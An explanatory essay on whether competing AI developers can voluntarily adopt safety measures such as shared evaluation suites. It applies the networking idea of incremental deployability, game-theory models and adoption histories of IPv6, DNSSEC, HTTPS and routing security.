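# Incremental deployability and the voluntary adoption of AI safety standards by competing developers

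## What is incremental deployability, and which problem among AI developers could it solve?

AI companies can make advanced systems safer in ways that take money and time. For example, they can test a new model for dangerous abilities and delay its release until they have dealt with any problems they find. A company may well favour such a measure but not adopt it, because it would spend the money and time while its competitors carried on as before.

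Suppose several companies think a shared evaluation suite would be useful. This is a common set of tests, such as tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, with common rules for running them and reporting the results. Running the suite takes ten specialists three weeks, and the company can't sell the model until they finish. A company that runs it alone falls three weeks behind the rest, so each waits for the others, even though none would fall behind if they all ran it.

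The companies in question are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) defines frontier systems as highly capable models that could turn out to have dangerous abilities. Few companies build such systems. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve developers that had published a frontier safety framework, a company's policy on what dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

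Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the situation as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if all of them took care, but each believes it would do better by taking less care, given what it expects the others to do. Testing uses resources that could go into faster development, so a company that cuts its testing gains ground on the others, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. This assumes that coming first is an advantage, and they acknowledge that it may not be, since companies that enter a market late can use the leader's research and know more about what customers want. They offer their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

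Engineers who design Internet protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data) have long had a similar problem. Nobody can order every computer owner to install a new protocol, and many protocols do nothing for the first owner who installs them. A protocol is *incrementally deployable* if early adopters benefit from it before others have adopted it. For AI, this raises two questions. Can anyone build a safety measure that benefits the first developer to adopt it? And does the idea still work when the adopters are competitors, who can gain from each other's delays?

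### The engineers' definition

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) defines a protocol as incrementally deployable if early adopters get "some benefit" from it even though the rest of the Internet does not yet use it. Thaler and Aboba wrote the paper for the Internet Architecture Board, a senior technical committee. It is number 5218 in the Requests for Comments (RFCs), the series in which Internet engineers publish standards and advice.

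Thaler and Aboba name three aspects of incremental deployability. A protocol is more likely to succeed if a single organisation can adopt it alone, if it helps when only one end of a connection has it, and if those who upgrade can still communicate with those who have not. Their usual example is network address translation, which lets all the devices in a home share one Internet address. Whoever installs it benefits immediately, and nobody else has to change anything. The opposite extreme is a flag day, a date on which everyone must switch because partial adoption does not work.

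Thaler and Aboba compared protocols that had spread with others that had not, and concluded that the most important factors in early success were filling a real need and being incrementally deployable. Technical quality mattered much less, and they remark that many successful protocols would not pass the engineers' own review today. Their evidence is a handful of case studies chosen as illustrations, and one of the most successful protocols among them was not incrementally deployable. This was IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol on which the Internet grew up. It spread anyway, partly because there were so few machines to convert that a flag day was manageable. The ARPANET, the American defence research network that preceded the Internet, made the switch on 1 January 1983, as Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond recount in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026).

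### Some benefit and enough benefit

The definition requires only some benefit. Thaler and Aboba use a separate term, positive net value, for a benefit that exceeds the cost. A company that is alone in running a shared suite may find faults in its model that it would otherwise have missed, and still be worse off after paying the testers and waiting three weeks. The costs Thaler and Aboba count include equipment, retraining, interference with an organisation's existing processes, and changes to how it makes money.

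Ideally, every organisation that has to change something should see a net benefit. According to Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170), a transition is easiest when the benefits go to those who bear the costs. Sometimes somebody has to arrange this. Governments have offered tax breaks or made it costly not to switch, programmers have given software away, and designers have limited a protocol to uses in which everyone involved benefits on balance.

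The burden of adopting many protocols outweighs the benefit at first, but the benefit becomes greater than the burden later, as others adopt them. Thaler and Aboba warn that if the others never do, early adopters are left worse off, so going first is a gamble. According to Thaler, protocols of this kind are the more common case, and the natural incentive is to delay adopting them.

Some made-up figures show how this works. Say that running the suite costs a company $4.5 million in salaries and delayed sales, and catches faults that would have cost it $3 million. Say also that each other company that runs the suite adds $1 million to what an adopter gets, because customers can now compare results. The net gain from adopting is what a company gets by adopting minus what it gets by not adopting, given how many others have adopted. If *n* others have adopted, and a company that stays out gets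 nothing either way, the net gain in millions of dollars is

3 + *n* − 4.5 = *n* − 1.5

The first company to adopt the suite would lose $1.5 million, the second would lose $500,000, and the third would gain $500,000. This rise in value with each new adopter is a network effect. Critical mass is the number of adopters beyond which each further company gains by joining, in this case two. Once the third company has joined, the first two also come out ahead. The suite is incrementally deployable by Thaler and Aboba's definition, since even a lone adopter gets $3 million of benefit, but no company considering only its own finances would adopt it first.

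The calculation so far assumes that staying out brings nothing, but a company may gain more from staying out as more of its rivals adopt. One reason is free riding, which means benefiting from others' adoption without paying for one's own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of security, where a company benefits when its competitors protect their systems better but would rather not pay for the same protection itself. Another reason is competition, since customers who cannot wait for an adopter's late release will buy from somebody else. If staying out brings in $1 million for each rival that adopts, the *n* cancels out and the net gain from adopting is −$1.5 million however many have joined. There is then no critical mass to reach, so signing up more companies does not help. Cutting the cost of the suite to $2.5 million would help, because every company would then gain by adopting,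 whatever the others did.

However, Avramopoulos (2012) argues in *Architectural innovation* that incremental deployability is neither sufficient nor necessary for a technology to spread. His example is congestion control, the part of the protocol TCP that makes a computer send more slowly when the network is crowded. A sender who ignored it would get more capacity straight away, so ignoring it is incrementally deployable, yet TCP has not been displaced. Avramopoulos's explanation is that other senders would retaliate by ignoring it too, and the first to do so would lose in the long run. His model assumes similar users sharing one link, and real networks are messier, but it shows how people who look ahead might turn down an immediate gain.

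### From networks to AI developers

Incremental deployability applies to AI safety only by analogy, and the analogy could fail. Protocols connect machines, but passing a safety test doesn't make a model work any better with other models.

Mueller and Yoo (2025) run into this difficulty in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They argue, largely from the record of the Internet and other digital technologies, that voluntary private standards are the most promising way to govern AI. But they grant that while companies have strong reasons to adopt standards that let products work together, other standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, impose costs and bring no immediate, tangible benefit. For these, Mueller and Yoo rely on outside pressure: the threat of regulation, the risk of lawsuits, and public anger at companies that choose the weaker standard.

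AI developers already share a standard that benefits those who adopt it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which AI systems use outside tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and by March 2025 its competitor OpenAI was supporting it across its products without being required to. So rivalry alone does not stop frontier developers from sharing a standard. Bucknall and colleagues, who recount this history, expect security measures for such protocols to be harder to get adopted, as they were on the Internet, where early adopters faced large upfront costs and in some cases gained almost nothing unless everyone else adopted the measures too. They say they have not measured any security deficit in MCP, and their forecast rests on the resemblance to the Internet. Their paper is the closest earlier statement of the analogy, but it covers protocols for AI agents (systems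 that act on a user's behalf) and does not address how rival developers might come to share a safety standard.

AI safety researchers have developed a related idea without reference to networks. They use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up to make sure that an AI system does what people want. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the case for a negative alignment tax*, recommends looking for techniques that make a system more capable as well as safer, since even a greedy developer would then have to use them. It gives the example of training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which made GPT-4 both more useful and better behaved than the raw model underneath. One reader replied that refusing harmful requests still limits what users can do. Another pointed out that the money might have bought more capability if the developer had spent it elsewhere, in which case the tax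 is positive. That seems right, and it applies to any claim that safety work benefits a developer, because the work has to be compared with the best other use of the same people and computers. Incremental deployability adds the question of how the benefit of adopting changes with the number of others who have adopted.

Safety measures start at a disadvantage under Thaler's principle about costs and benefits. Askell and colleagues observe that the harms from an AI system often fall on people who neither made it nor bought it, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm that they do not pay for. A test suite might avert a disaster without earning its developer any money. The first developer to adopt it would be rewarded only if it also had some other benefit, such as catching faults before customers find them or producing results that a large buyer wants to see.

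Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely. One of them, low exposure, is close to the engineers' idea of incremental deployability. Exposure is what a company stands to lose if it cooperates and the others do not. A measure that leaves even a lone adopter better off removes that exposure. In *On incremental deployability*, Avramopoulos (2018) notes that improvements that build on the existing network are typically incrementally deployable but smaller than those that come from starting afresh. Similarly, a test suite that requires very little of its first user may not find many problems.

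AI developers have one advantage over network engineers, which is that there are fewer of them. Thaler writes that a flag day, when everyone switches at once, becomes impractical once many parties are involved, but a dozen companies could in principle agree on a date. The ARPANET's flag day is weak evidence that they would, because the ARPANET was a single government project with no customers to lose. Thaler notes that competitors have an economic reason not to switch if they might lose customers, and that an outside body can help by getting them all to switch at about the same time. He credits the Internet Society with doing this for World IPv6 Launch, a coordinated start for IPv4's successor. He also warns that wishful thinking can mislead people who analyse others' incentives. People who want AI to be safe have an obvious motive to believe that safety is profitable.

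## When does adoption spread without an agreement?

Whether a safety measure can spread without an agreement depends on how a developer's net gain from adopting it changes as others adopt. This net gain is *g*(*k*) when *k* others have adopted. A developer that considers only its own finances adopts if *g*(*k*) is above zero.

If *g*(0) is above zero and *g* stays positive as others join, one developer will adopt alone and the rest will follow. This is incremental deployability in a stricter sense than Thaler and Aboba's, because the lone adopter has to gain more than it loses. If *g* is negative at first and positive later, the measure spreads only once enough developers have adopted it, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. If *g* is negative for every *k*, no developer will adopt, however many others have. This is a prisoner's dilemma if all the developers would be better off if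 they all adopted.

### Five developers and one suite

Suppose there are five identical developers, and running a shared evaluation suite costs each of them $3 million. A developer that runs it gets a private benefit worth $2 million from finding faults in its own model, plus $1 million for each other developer that runs the suite. Whether adoption spreads depends largely on whether developers that stay out also get this extra benefit.

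Companies that haven't adopted a standard might not share in the extra benefit from wider adoption. If that benefit comes from customers comparing results, a company with no results gets nothing from it, so the benefit is members-only. But if adopters publish the weaknesses they find, and other companies' models have the same weaknesses, the benefit is public because any company can read the findings and fix its own model.

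An adopter gets 2 + *k* − 3 = *k* − 1 in both cases. A developer that stays out gets nothing in the members-only case and *k* in the public case.

| Others who have adopted (*k*) | Adopter gets | Members-only: non-adopter gets | Members-only: *g*(*k*) | Public: non-adopter gets | Public: *g*(*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
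| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The members-only case is a stag hunt with *g*(*k*) = *k* − 1. A developer loses 1 by adopting alone, breaks even if one other has adopted, and gains if at least two others have. If all five adopt, each gets 3.

In the public case, *g*(*k*) is always −1, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Universal adoption would again give each developer 3, but a developer that drops out while the other four keep the standard gets 4. Each adoption lowers the adopter's payoff by 1 and raises the payoff of each of the other four by 1, so the group gains 3 in total.

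Before anyone has adopted, the two cases look the same from outside, because in both, five developers decline to run a suite that they would all like to see in general use. However, help affects the two cases differently. If the cost falls from 3 to 2.5, the members-only *g*(*k*) becomes *k* − 0.5, so one adopter is now enough to bring in the rest. In the public case, *g*(*k*) rises to −0.5 and still nobody adopts. A temporary subsidy that lasts until all five have joined is enough in the members-only case, because by then a developer would lose 3 by leaving. In the public case, they would all leave when the subsidy ended.

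If the cost falls to 1.5, *g*(0) is 0.5 in both cases. *g*(*k*) rises with *k* in the members-only case and stays at 0.5 in the public case, so every developer adopts regardless of what the others do, and each ends up with 4.5. A private benefit larger than the cost solves either problem. That is a good reason to look for one first, because finding one removes the need to work out which problem the developers have.

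Many measures will fall between the two cases. Say that developers that stay out get a share *s* of the extra benefit. At the original cost of 3,

*g*(*k*) = (1 − *s*)*k* − 1

If half the benefit leaks to outsiders, a developer strictly gains by joining only once three others have adopted. If more than three quarters leaks, a developer is better off staying out even when the other four have adopted, and the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma. This is a problem for safety work because adopters who publish everything they learn do the most good for outsiders but also give them the least reason to join.

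The net gain can also fall as others adopt, and rivalry between the adopters is one possible cause. Guérin (2018), in *Network Technology Adoption*, a talk on why good network technologies often fail to spread, allows for a fall of this kind. In his basic model the value of adopting, when a share *x* of users have adopted, is

*v* + *αx* − *βx*/(1 − *x*) − *c*

Here *v* is what the technology is worth to a user when nobody else has adopted it, *c* is its cost, and *αx* is the network effect. The term *βx*/(1 − *x*) represents crowding, which is small at first and grows without limit as *x* approaches 1, like delays on a busy road. If *v* exceeds *c*, *g*(0) is positive and adoption starts unaided, but it can stop before everyone adopts if crowding offsets the other gains.

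### Why a stag hunt can go either way

The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, or join a deer hunt that fails unless enough others join too. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, applies the story to the Internet, where the deer is a better technology and the hare is the one already in use. He defines a stag hunt as a game in which the payoff from adopting rises with the number of adopters, the payoff from staying out is constant, everyone prefers universal adoption to none, and a lone adopter loses.

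Avramopoulos considers the constant-payoff condition often realistic for network technologies, since people who keep the old technology are usually no better or worse off when others switch. The condition is less plausible for AI safety, where a developer may well benefit from its rivals' care, and it fails in the public case above.

His smallest example has two players. If both adopt, each gets 10. If only one adopts, it loses 1 and the other gets 0. If neither adopts, both get 0. Both adopting and neither adopting are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists have found it very hard to predict which of the two will occur. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who wrote the standard work on the question, judged that the rational choice was for both to adopt, but Harsanyi later changed his mind.

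Whether a player adopts depends on what it expects the others to do, but it doesn't need much confidence that they will adopt. In the two-player example, a risk-neutral player should adopt if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the other will. In the members-only case, a developer should adopt if it expects, on average, more than one of the other four to adopt.

A developer needs to be much more confident that others will adopt a measure when it works only if everybody adopts it. Suppose the suite costs each developer 3 and gives each a benefit of 6, but only if all five run it. If a developer is 80% sure that each of the others will adopt, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four will is about 41%. The expected benefit is then about 2.5, which is less than the cost, so the developer should not adopt. Adoption is much more likely to start if the suite is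 useful with three adopters.

### Steps that one player can take alone

Engineers use "incrementally deployable" loosely, but Avramopoulos defines it mathematically. In this definition, a state is a combination of choices, one for each player. A state is incrementally deployable against another if players can reach it from that other state through a series of switches, each made by a single player who gains by switching.

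Because the five developers are identical, the number of adopters fully describes a state. In the members-only case, arrows lead from two adopters to three, four and five. The only arrow from one adopter leads back to zero, because the lone adopter gains by dropping the standard, and no arrows lead out of zero. Universal adoption is therefore incrementally deployable against a state with two adopters but not against a state with none.

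In the public case, all the arrows point down from five adopters to zero, so non-adoption is incrementally deployable against universal adoption. Each developer gains 1 when it leaves, but once all have left, each has 0 instead of 3. This can happen because the definition requires only that each step benefit the player who takes it, and a series of such steps can leave everyone worse off.

On this approach, a state is an equilibrium if no other state is incrementally deployable against it. The members-only case has two equilibria, at zero and at five. The public case has one, at zero, and cutting the cost to 1.5 moves that equilibrium to five.

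However, arrows can form a loop. For example, a small developer might always want to use the same tests as the market leader, while the leader always wants tests that nobody else uses. The small developer copies the leader, the leader changes its tests, and the cycle never ends. Avramopoulos treats such a loop as a possible outcome too, provided that no path leads out of it. He proves that every finite game has at least one outcome of this kind, either a single state or a loop. The single states are the Nash equilibria in which no player chooses at random.

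Avramopoulos also considers a looser rule that allows any step that does the player no harm. This matters in the members-only case, where a developer joining one other breaks even. Under the looser rule it might join, and then the third, fourth and fifth developers would gain by joining, so one developer committed to the suite could be enough to bring in everyone. But the first developer to join still loses 1, and Avramopoulos proposes insurance and voting schemes to get players past that first step.

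In *On incremental deployability* (2018), Avramopoulos extends the definition to large populations. A strategy is incrementally deployable against its rival if its users do better at every possible mix of the two, from everyone using one to everyone using the other. For a safety measure, *g* would have to be positive at every mix, with no critical mass to reach. He shows that the Nash equilibria are the strategies against which no other strategy is incrementally deployable in this sense.

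### Players who look ahead

The arrows describe players who take a step when it benefits them immediately. In Avramopoulos's 2012 account of congestion control, people look further ahead and pass up immediate gains for fear of retaliation, so incremental deployability cannot fully explain what spreads.

In his example, two senders share a link that carries 100 units of traffic. If both use congestion control, each gets 50. If one ignores it, that sender gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both ignore it, the link clogs up and each gets 15. In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each sender gets more by ignoring congestion control, whatever the other does.

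But senders meet repeatedly. Suppose each uses congestion control in the first round and afterwards keeps using it only if the other did so in the previous round. A sender that stops using it gains 40 immediately and loses 35 in every later round. Avramopoulos uses a condition from the political scientist Michael Taylor to show that both senders can keep using congestion control if they care enough about the future. With these figures, each sender has to value the next round at least 53% as much as the present one.

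The same condition applies to the five developers in the public case. If each new model is a round, a developer that drops the suite saves 1 now but loses 3 in each later round, because the others drop it in response. Universal adoption can therefore last, even in a prisoner's dilemma, if each developer values the next round at least a quarter as much as this one. The developers must also be able to see whether the others really ran the tests, and they must be prepared to stop testing if another developer stops, which is an unattractive threat for a safety measure. Retaliation gives nobody a reason to start testing, because if nobody has ever run the suite, carrying on without it is an equilibrium too.

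Avramopoulos argues that if the people who run the Internet look ahead when they keep congestion control, they presumably also look ahead when they turn down new protocols. They would see that everybody could gain from a protocol that does nothing for its first user, so the lack of an immediate gain can't fully explain why they turn it down. He blames risk aversion. People tend to prefer a certain outcome to a gamble, even one that is better on average, and the failure of earlier protocols makes them doubt that others will adopt a new one.

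He attributes the success of congestion control to three differences from a new protocol. It has worked for decades, so people expect others to keep using it. It was introduced when the Internet was much smaller. And the network would collapse without it, whereas things stay as they are if a new protocol isn't adopted. A new AI evaluation suite would share only the second advantage, since the group of developers is small. It would have no history of success, and nothing would break for developers that declined it.

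Avramopoulos shows that fear of retaliation could keep congestion control in place, but not that it does. Most people never choose how their computer shares a link and use whatever their software came with. If habit explains the success of congestion control, that success is little evidence of how far ahead anyone looks.

### A standard that everyone wants

Looking ahead can also solve a stag hunt. Suppose that in the members-only case the five developers decide one after another, in public, and cannot reverse their decisions. Once two have adopted, the rest gain by joining. The second developer knows this, so it adopts if the first has. The first knows that too, so it adopts and ends up with 3. All five therefore adopt, even though the first does not gain immediately.

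The economists Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of sharing a standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when a better one is available. They found that this trap, which they call excess inertia, can occur when information is incomplete, but not when firms have the same preferences and complete information.

A small change to the example shows how developers can fail to adopt a standard they all prefer. Suppose each developer knows that it would benefit if all of them used the suite, but doesn't know whether the others see it the same way. The first to decide thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the other four would follow it, and that otherwise none would. It would gain 3 from adopting if they followed and lose 1 if they didn't, which is an average loss of 0.2, so it stays out. If the others hold the same opinion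 of one another, they stay out too, even though all five would have followed a first adopter.

Farrell and Saloner discuss how far communication between developers can help solve this problem. Announcements are more useful when only adopters benefit. In the members-only case, a developer has no reason to lie about its plans, because it gains from others' adoption only if it adopts too. In the public case, each developer gains 1 whenever another adopts, so it has a reason to promise to run the suite and then not do it.

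A year later, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examined industries where people already use an old standard and can only move gradually. Early adopters then bear more than their share of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else, which slows the change. But an industry may also switch too readily, because a new standard strands the people who stay with the old one and the adopters don't bear that loss. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum. A developer with years of results from its own tests is in a similar position to the users of an old standard, since it may not be able to compare those results with results from a new test suite.

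### Developers who differ

The five developers are identical, unlike real ones. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) builds a theory around differences between people. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. It is the point where the person's net benefit becomes positive, which in the notation used here is the smallest *k* for which *g*(*k*) is above zero.

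Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer would probably call the first a mob and the second a group of peaceful citizens with one troublemaker.

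The effect also appears when thresholds are not so evenly spaced. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve, keeping the average at 25 and varying the spread. When the thresholds are close together, only a few people riot. As the spread widens, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

A suite can therefore spread among developers even if the average one would lose by adopting it alone. Suppose that in the members-only case one developer already employs testers, so its cost is only 1.5. It adopts alone and gains 0.5. A second developer, with a cost of 2.5, then gains 0.5 by joining. The other three still have a cost of 3, but they join too because two developers have already adopted. All five adopt even though their average cost is 2.6, well above the private benefit of 2. If the second developer's cost were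 also 3, it would only break even by joining, and the suite might never spread beyond the first.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for everyone to join. For every number *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* members must have thresholds of *L* or lower. Even a very keen group can fail this test. If everyone has a threshold of 1, nobody joins because each member is waiting for one other person to join first.

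In the public case, differences between developers help much less. The developer with a cost of 1.5 adopts alone, and the others get the benefit without joining. The others have no threshold, since no number of adopters would lead them to join. Granovetter accepts that his theory is of little use where most people's choices do not depend on what others do.

Adoption can sometimes start by chance. Macy and Evtushenko changed the model so that people occasionally act before enough others have joined to meet their threshold, or drop out after joining. A little of this randomness could set off a movement in groups where nobody was willing to start, and it worked better in larger groups. If each member has a 1% chance of starting by accident, the chance that at least one does is 63% in a group of 100 but only 5% in a group of five. A small group such as the frontier developers is therefore less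 likely to start adopting by chance, though it may find it easier to agree on a date.

For adoption to spread, other developers also have to know that someone has adopted. Granovetter points out that people who are embarrassed to be among the first to act may hide what they have done, so many others would be ready to act if they knew the true number. A developer that runs the suite without telling anyone does nothing to encourage the next developer to adopt it.

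### Known payoffs and identical players

All these results depend on knowing what adoption is worth, which the researchers mostly assume is known. Avramopoulos takes the players' incentives as given and well understood. Granovetter lets people differ but assumes they have complete information. Guérin treats all users as alike in his basic model, for simplicity, and says such models offer broad guidelines, not design recipes. Farrell and Saloner's result about incomplete information shows how much can depend on this assumption.

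The assumption that developers know their private benefit in advance is doubtful for an evaluation suite, because much of that benefit comes from faults that nobody has found yet. A developer may not know whether its *g*(0) is positive until it has paid for the tests and run them. The first company to run a suite therefore gives the others evidence of the suite's value, which the five-developer example leaves out. This gives each developer another reason to wait for someone else to go first.

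Thresholds are also hard to measure in advance. Granovetter reports one test, by David Dozier, on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated the women's thresholds from data on 18 of the villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of standard methods when his estimates explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Even the good results need caution, because some of the information he used would not have been available beforehand. Anyone predicting adoption among a dozen developers, with no earlier suites to learn from, would have much less data.

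Granovetter also assumes that each person's net benefit crosses zero only once. He gives an exception: people in an unfamiliar town may avoid a restaurant both when it is empty and when it is too crowded. In such cases, he says, participation may never settle down. The same could happen if developers want to be among the few that can advertise a safety result, because *g* might be positive for the first two or three adopters and negative for the rest.

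Finally, a measure can spread even if it is ineffective. Granovetter describes a study of delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to break the law but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. The same could happen with a weak evaluation suite if customers become suspicious of any company that has not run it. Each new adopter then puts the remaining companies at a greater disadvantage, so even if the tests find nothing, *g*(*k*) rises with *k*, as in the members-only case.

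## What happened to Internet protocols that needed other adopters?

Network address translation and SSH benefited early adopters, and both became very common. IPv6, DNSSEC and secure versions of the routing protocol BGP gave early adopters much less, and these protocols spread slowly or hardly at all. Encrypted web traffic is more puzzling, because it stalled for years and then became normal.

### Network address translation and SSH

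Network address translation (NAT), which lets several devices share one Internet address, benefits whoever pays to install it. Thaler and Aboba acknowledge that its specification was incomplete, so products behaved unpredictably, and that it caused problems for some applications. It spread anyway because addresses were hard to get and people had no alternative. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, the body that distributes Internet addresses in the Asia Pacific, describes NAT as an ordinary part of today's home and Internet provider networks.

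SSH lets someone control a distant computer over an encrypted connection. It replaced tools such as telnet, which sent passwords in a form that eavesdroppers could read. SSH needs software at both ends, but both ends usually belong to the same organisation, which can switch all its machines and get nearly the full benefit without waiting for other organisations. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, call this subnetwork adoption. They add that SSH worked much like the commands it replaced, so switching took little effort.

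The alternatives to SSH needed a central key server or some other way of distributing keys in advance. SSH accepts an unfamiliar server's key on the first connection and checks for the same key afterwards. According to Thaler and Aboba, experts criticised this "leap of faith", but users liked it. An attacker who intercepts the first connection can impersonate the server, so the designers gave up some security for a protocol that people could start using immediately. SSH is now the standard way to manage servers remotely.

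### IPv6

IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, compared with 32 for IPv4, so IPv6 has vastly more addresses. Internet providers, websites and equipment makers all have to pay to adopt IPv6, and at first they got almost nothing in return. A computer with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so early adopters had to keep running IPv4 as well. Network address translation (NAT) also made IPv6 less urgent by letting multiple devices share one IPv4 address.

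The first IPv6 standard came out in December 1995, and Guérin describes the period up to 2009 as stagnation. Providers had plenty of IPv4 addresses and no reason to upgrade, websites had no reason to support a protocol with few users, and equipment makers invested little in it. IPv6 therefore stayed slow and unreliable, which gave everyone another reason to wait. In 2009, barely 40% of websites with IPv6 worked as well over it as over IPv4, but by 2013 the share had reached 80%. Guérin attributes the change to better technology, government mandates, publicity, and above all a shortage of IPv4 addresses, which now cost money.

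Ford (2026) reports in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* that 50.10% of Google's users reached it over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the figure had passed half. Ford's average across several sources is 43%, and APNIC's estimate is 42%. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that Google's number reflects people watching YouTube. IPv6's share of traffic can be lower still, and Bush cites a large exchange in Seattle where it is about 10%.

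Adoption also differs greatly between countries, from 73% in France to 10% in Spain. One reason, according to APNIC, is that established providers had already invested in IPv4 and wanted a return on it. Newer companies had no such investment, and IPv6 could reduce their total costs. APNIC gives the example of the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio. So some newcomers probably stood to gain overall from adopting IPv6 while their older competitors still stood to lose, much as a few people in Granovetter's crowds are willing to go first.

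### DNSSEC and encrypted web traffic

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory computers use to find the address behind a name such as example.com. DNSSEC lets the owner of a name sign its entries, so that anyone who looks them up can detect a forgery. Much of the work falls to the owner, who has to create and replace keys and can make the site unreachable by mistake. The benefit goes to visitors, and only if their resolver, the server that looks up names for them, checks the signatures. DNSSEC also raises costs for the companies that run top-level domains such as .com. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate that it could double or triple the bandwidth these companies need.

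After 20 years, DNSSEC is still uncommon. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2026) reports that checking was at 36% and signing at 7% in 2025. An article on the industry site CircleID argues that the 7% is better evidence of what domain owners want, because Internet providers largely determine which resolver their customers use. Signing and checking also rarely occur together. In TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from the network company Cloudflare, 9.9% of lookups between July and September were for signed names, but fewer than 0.6% ended in a complete check.

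Adoption is much higher in some national domains. About 60% of Dutch names use DNSSEC, apparently because of financial and other incentives, according to CircleID (2023). More than half of Czech, Norwegian and Swedish names use it too. These domains use the same protocol as the rest, so its design alone can't explain the low global figure.

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. When Ozment and Schechter wrote, a site owner had to buy a certificate for between $20 and almost $1,000, install it, and pay for extra computing power. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and it became common among shops and banks but did not spread much further. Fewer than 300,000 certificates existed, while .com alone had 40 million domain names.

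Ozment and Schechter trace part of the difficulty to a problem with any protocol that proves where a message came from. As long as some honest senders don't use the protocol, a receiver can't tell their messages from forgeries. If the receiver accepts messages without proof, an attacker can leave the proof out, but if it rejects them, it loses contact with everyone who hasn't adopted the protocol. SSH addresses this problem by remembering which servers have identified themselves before, and DNSSEC by having each domain state which of the names below it are signed, but browsers in 2006 had no secure way to tell which sites should use HTTPS.

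Two later changes gave website owners more reason to encrypt their sites. In December 2015 a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt opened to the public, offering free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". Free certificates made encryption cheaper to adopt, and the warnings penalized sites that went without it. Most web traffic is now encrypted. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate because they came so close together, but the order probably mattered. A browser that issued such warnings in 2006 would have shown them on nearly every site, and people would have learned to ignore them.

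Ozment and Schechter's model fits this history fairly well. In the model, a user adopts once the benefit, which grows with the share of users who have adopted, exceeds a fixed cost. If universal adoption would be worth three times the cost to each user, and the benefit rises in a straight line, adoption sustains itself once a third of users have joined. Ozment and Schechter think it more realistic that the benefit rises quickly at first and then levels off, so a smaller share is enough. They suggest reaching that point by requiring everyone or a chosen group to adopt, bundling the protocol with something useful, designing it for use inside organisations, getting groups to adopt together, or subsidising the cost.

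Their model assumes that an adopter never loses when somebody else adopts. That is reasonable for encryption, but it rules out cases where a company wants to be the only one with a certificate to show customers.

Jantzen and Thomassen want DNSSEC to copy the automation of Let's Encrypt. Several national domains, including the Swiss and Swedish ones, already update the necessary records automatically. The .com domain, which has 42% of the world's names, can't do so until ICANN, the organisation that oversees the domain system, approves. Automation would make signing easier and safer. But on the web, browsers also warned users about sites without HTTPS, and easier signing would not by itself put pressure on domain owners who are content without it.

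### How routing security spread

The Internet's networks use a protocol called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in check on these announcements, so a network can divert another network's traffic, deliberately or by mistake, by announcing the other network's addresses. RPKI, a system of signed records, lets the holder of a block of addresses state which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject any announcement that contradicts the record, a practice called route-origin validation.

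A signed record protects its owner only if other networks reject false announcements, and a network can reject them only if owners have signed. Hermoso (2026), in *Routing security in APAC*, explains that operators tend to sign first because the risk is low and the tools are good, but put off rejecting routes because they fear losing legitimate traffic.

Large networks helped break the deadlock. On 11 February 2019 the American carrier AT&T began rejecting invalid routes from its peers, the networks with which it exchanges traffic directly. Borkenhagen (2019), in *AT&T/as7018 now drops invalid prefixes from peers*, says this affected about 5,000 blocks of addresses. Traffic could still reach roughly half of them by another route. The invalid routes had together carried only a couple of gigabits per second, very little for a carrier of AT&T's size, so going first caused it little disruption.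 Snijders (2019), forwarding the news to Latin American operators, wrote that such moves made the benefits of signing "more and more tangible".

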